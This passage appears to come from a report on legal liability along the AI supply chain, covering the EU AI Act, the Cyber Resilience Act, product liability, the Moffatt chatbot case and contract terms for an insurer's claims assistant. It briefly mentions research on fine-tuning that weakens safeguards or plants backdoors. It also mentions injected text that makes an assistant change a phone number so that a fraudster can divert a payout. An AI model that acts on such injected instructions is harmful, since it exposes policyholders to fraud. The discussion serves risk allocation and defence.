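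The summary in the European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways a customer can take on the provider's role: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. In the first case, the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 25* allows companies to divide the duties differently by contract. A bank that rebrands a supplier's credit-scoring system could therefore leave the technical duties with the supplier, if the supplier agreed to keep them.

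The article also requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems, including models, to set out in a written agreement the information and technical help they will provide, as CERRE, a Brussels research centre, explains in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026). An integrator can use this in negotiations, but only if its system is high-risk. Free and open-source components, such as a volunteer's library for reading PDFs, are exempt. General-purpose models are not, so the rule still applies to a company that gives away a large open-weight model.

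### When fine-tuning makes someone a model provider

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can also become the provider of the modified model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

A common estimate of training computation is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens, measured in basic arithmetic operations. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the boundary would be 2.1 × 10²⁴.

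Suppose the software firm fine-tunes that model on 20,000 claims conversations of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times. That is 60 million tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/83,000 of the boundary. Crossing it would require training on 5 trillion tokens, far more text than the insurer has ever produced.

Ordinary fine-tuning will therefore almost never make a company a model provider. This spares small firms the paperwork, and even a company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to the effect on security. Both the weakened safeguards that Qi and colleagues reported and the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted can be produced with far less computation than the threshold. The Commission perhaps had little choice, since computation is much easier to measure than damage to safeguards.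 For most modified models, then, a contract has to make the fine-tuner responsible for testing the result.

The boundary applies only to models, so a firm that stays far below it can still become the provider of a high-risk system by using the model to score job applicants.

### Components and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. It places most duties on the manufacturer, the company that markets the product under its own name. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer has to check the components it builds in, including open-source ones. If it finds a flaw in a component, it has to tell whoever maintains it and share any fix it has written. Commercial users already owe volunteer maintainers this help in fairness, and the Act makes it a legal duty.

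The reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must report a flaw in its product, including one in a component, once it learns that attackers are exploiting it. It must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security.

| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours |
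| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

Suppose a company sells an installable claims program that contains LiteLLM, and learns at 9 am on a Monday that attackers are using a flaw in it. The company's early warning is due by 9 am on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9 am on Thursday. Both go through a shared platform to a national response team and the EU cybersecurity agency. The company must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, what they can do about it.

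If a supplier takes 48 hours to tell the company about an attack, the delay doesn't make the company's report late, because the reporting period starts when the company learns of the attack, but the customers still lose those two days. A maintainer who doesn't earn money from the code doesn't have a manufacturer's duties, but a company that sells an open-source product, as LiteLLM's maker does, can have them.

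The Act generally doesn't cover a website on its own, but it does cover server functions that a product needs in order to work. The insurer's assistant on a web page is therefore probably outside the Act. If the insurer puts the same assistant in a mobile app under its own name, it may become the manufacturer and have to send the reports.

### Product liability after 9 December 2026

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act let authorities act against companies, while the EU's revised Product Liability Directive helps injured people claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and, as SC Media notes, explicitly covers software, including AI. Claimants must show that a defect in the product caused damage, and courts can consider the product's cybersecurity when deciding whether it was defective.

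Several companies can be liable for the same damage. Agent Liability EU's *AI liability chain provider deployer responsibility*, an unsigned guide, describes this as joint and several liability, meaning the injured person can recover the full amount from any of the companies and leave them to divide it among themselves. A manufacturer can't avoid liability to the injured person by showing that a hacker also contributed, or exclude it by contract. The developer's 12-month cap binds the software firm but not a member of the public.

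Under the directive, people can claim compensation only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged private property and destroyed private data. Companies can't claim, and the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or the invasion of privacy by itself. If an injected instruction changes a telephone number and a fraudster diverts a payment, the policyholder can't recover the money under the directive, but she may have a claim if a leaked psychiatric letter makes her ill.

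Free software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in that software, so it has a strong reason to follow the advice on patching.

### Standards that bind only by reference

Some of the most detailed security duties appear in documents that are not legally binding. The British government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, and ETSI developed EN 304 223 from it. Both contain 13 principles, cover a system from design to end of life, and use nearly the same roles.

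| | UK code | ETSI EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary government code | Voluntary European standard |
| How it can bind a company | A contract, or a buyer's purchasing rules | The same, or a later law that refers to it |
| Effect under the AI Act | None | No automatic presumption of compliance |

A company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the AI Act, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the Act. A standard gets this status only when the Commission lists it for that purpose. ETSI didn't write EN 304 223 in response to a Commission request under the Act, so advertising conformity with it doesn't show that a supplier meets Article 15.

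The documents are still useful in contracts. The insurer could require the software firm to meet specified provisions of EN 304 223 and show how it did so. The contract should name the company responsible for each provision, because ETSI's roles can overlap.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Courts can still apply ordinary law when a chatbot causes a loss that no statute specifically covers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, considered a case about the chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt asked it about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page stating that the airline didn't give the discount after travel.

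Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from one of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02, the figure CoSAI cites.

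*Moffatt* is good evidence that an operator will have trouble blaming its own chatbot, but it isn't a security case, because nobody attacked the chatbot. If a fraudster had planted the false answer, the tribunal would have had to decide whether the airline took reasonable care against that kind of attack. Injection attacks are publicly documented, so an operator today would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen one.

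The decision also doesn't help divide the loss among suppliers. The airline was the only respondent, so the tribunal didn't need to consider who built the chatbot or whether the airline could recover the money. Decisions of a small-claims tribunal don't bind other courts. For the insurer, the case is a warning that a customer will sue the company whose name is on the website.

### Would liability make suppliers protect their customers?

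Banks once treated the security of a customer's computer as the customer's problem. They now recognise familiar devices, look for unusual behaviour and ask customers to confirm risky payments separately. Some security specialists expect AI suppliers to make a similar change once they have to pay for their customers' losses.

American rules from 1979 limit how much a consumer can lose through an unauthorised electronic transfer, so banks pay for most of the fraud. Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to a limit. The sender's and recipient's companies each pay half, which gives the recipient's company a reason to close fraudsters' accounts, something the sender's company can't do. Splitting losses between a model developer and an integrator in a similar way would give both a reason to reduce successful prompt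 injections.

Business accounts in the United States offer a closer comparison, because liability for stolen funds depends partly on whether the bank offered "commercially reasonable" security. In *Patco* (2012), thieves had emptied a construction company's account, and an appeals court found that the bank's security procedures fell short. In *Choice Escrow* (2014), another appeals court ruled for the bank because the customer had refused a control that required two people to approve each transfer. The same approach could work for agents. A supplier would bear the loss if it didn't offer an approval step for risky actions, and a customer would bear it if they turned that step off.

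The effect of liability is hard to isolate in this history because banks also faced new regulations and rising fraud. Pressure on banks also doesn't guarantee good controls. After American regulators asked for stronger authentication in 2005, many banks showed each customer a previously chosen picture so that a fake site without it would look wrong. Researchers defeated the system within about a year, and in one study most users logged in even when the picture was missing.

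Banks also have information that model developers lack. A bank knows the account, the amount and the usual pattern of payments, and it can hold a transfer. The developer of the insurer's model doesn't have that context for a change of telephone number, so making it liable for every fraudulent change would push it towards blocking genuine ones too.

The most practical objection to full developer liability is cost. Suppose each firm pays the developer $60,000 a year, and one firm in 100 suffers a $2 million loss each year. Full liability would cost the developer an average of $20,000 per firm each year, so it would have to raise its prices by a third, turn away risky customers or require better controls. The policy would aim to make developers require better controls, but higher prices would hurt careful firms as well as careless ones, and large developers could absorb a bad year more easily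 than new competitors could.

Volunteers who publish open-source software have no revenue from which to pay for losses, and may stop publishing if held liable. The EU's exemptions for non-commercial software largely avoid this problem by leaving the cost with the companies that sell products containing it. The exemptions work less well for open weights, because the downloader can't inspect the training data. A large company that publishes weights to promote its other products shouldn't have the same protection as a volunteer.

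SC Media's commentator wants to end "as is" terms for commercial AI and let insurers price the remaining risk. He points out that cyber insurers spread multi-factor authentication by requiring it for coverage, and suggests they could do the same for human approval of risky actions. This may work faster than legislation, but insurers need reliable records of past losses to price a risk, and the surveys of agent incidents don't provide them.

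Each supplier should probably be liable for failures it could have prevented. The developer should pay more than a year's fees if intruders break into its hosted service or if it hides a known weakness. The integrator should pay for a missing access check, and the operator for a risk it chose to accept. Courts would need logs to tell these cases apart, so a party that fails to keep the logs it promised should have to prove that it wasn't at fault.

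### The rules applied to the insurer's assistant

Suppose the insurer operates in the EU and the assistant helps people with car and minor injury claims. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The assistant does neither, so it probably isn't a high-risk system. If the insurer later used the assistant's conversations to price health policies, it would change the system's purpose and could take on the full duties of a high-risk provider from 2 December 2027. It would also have to assess how this use would affect people's fundamental rights.

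The insurer may already be a provider under the Act's ordinary definition, which includes a company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. If policyholders see only the insurer's brand, the insurer probably has to make sure they know they are talking to a machine, even though the software firm wrote the code. The contract should state which company writes the notice telling them so and which one checks that it appears.

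Data protection law matters more for the assistant's daily work. The insurer decides why and how it uses the claims files, so it is the controller, and the software firm is a processor acting on its instructions. If a neighbour reads a medical letter, the insurer normally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the data protection authority. The firm has to tell the insurer without undue delay, and a contract can set a 24-hour deadline for this. Policyholders can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss.

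EU insurers are also subject to the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to most financial companies since January 2025. It requires their contracts with technology suppliers to cover help during an incident, among other things, and to include inspection rights when the service supports a critical or important function. The insurer can therefore tell the software firm that some of the clauses it wants are required by law. A firm that gets its model from a large developer with fixed terms may be unable to pass all of these clauses on to the developer, and the insurer should check this before signing.

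| What goes wrong | Who answers to the policyholder | Where the loss probably ends up |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour sees a medical letter because the firm left out a check | The insurer, and possibly the firm, under data protection law | The firm up to its cap, then the insurer |
| Injected text changes a telephone number and a fraudster diverts a payout | The insurer, if it still owes the claim | The insurer, unless the firm's harness skipped a required confirmation |
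| Intruders steal conversations from the developer's service | The insurer first | Mostly the insurer and the firm; the developer up to a year's fees |
| The assistant gives a wrong deadline for a claim | The insurer, on reasoning like that in *Moffatt* | The insurer, unless the firm promised accurate answers |
| A free library contains malware | The insurer first | The firm up to its cap, then the insurer; the volunteer pays nothing |

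The insurer is held responsible first in every row, and under the standard terms it also bears most of any large loss. In the first and fifth rows, it can shift more of the loss to the firm by negotiating a higher liability cap, but only if the firm has the money or the insurance to pay. If a firm with $500,000 in the bank signs a contract that makes it liable for $5 million, the insurer would still recover only about a tenth of that. The head of claims should ask for proof of the firm's insurance and check whether the policy excludes losses caused by AI agents.
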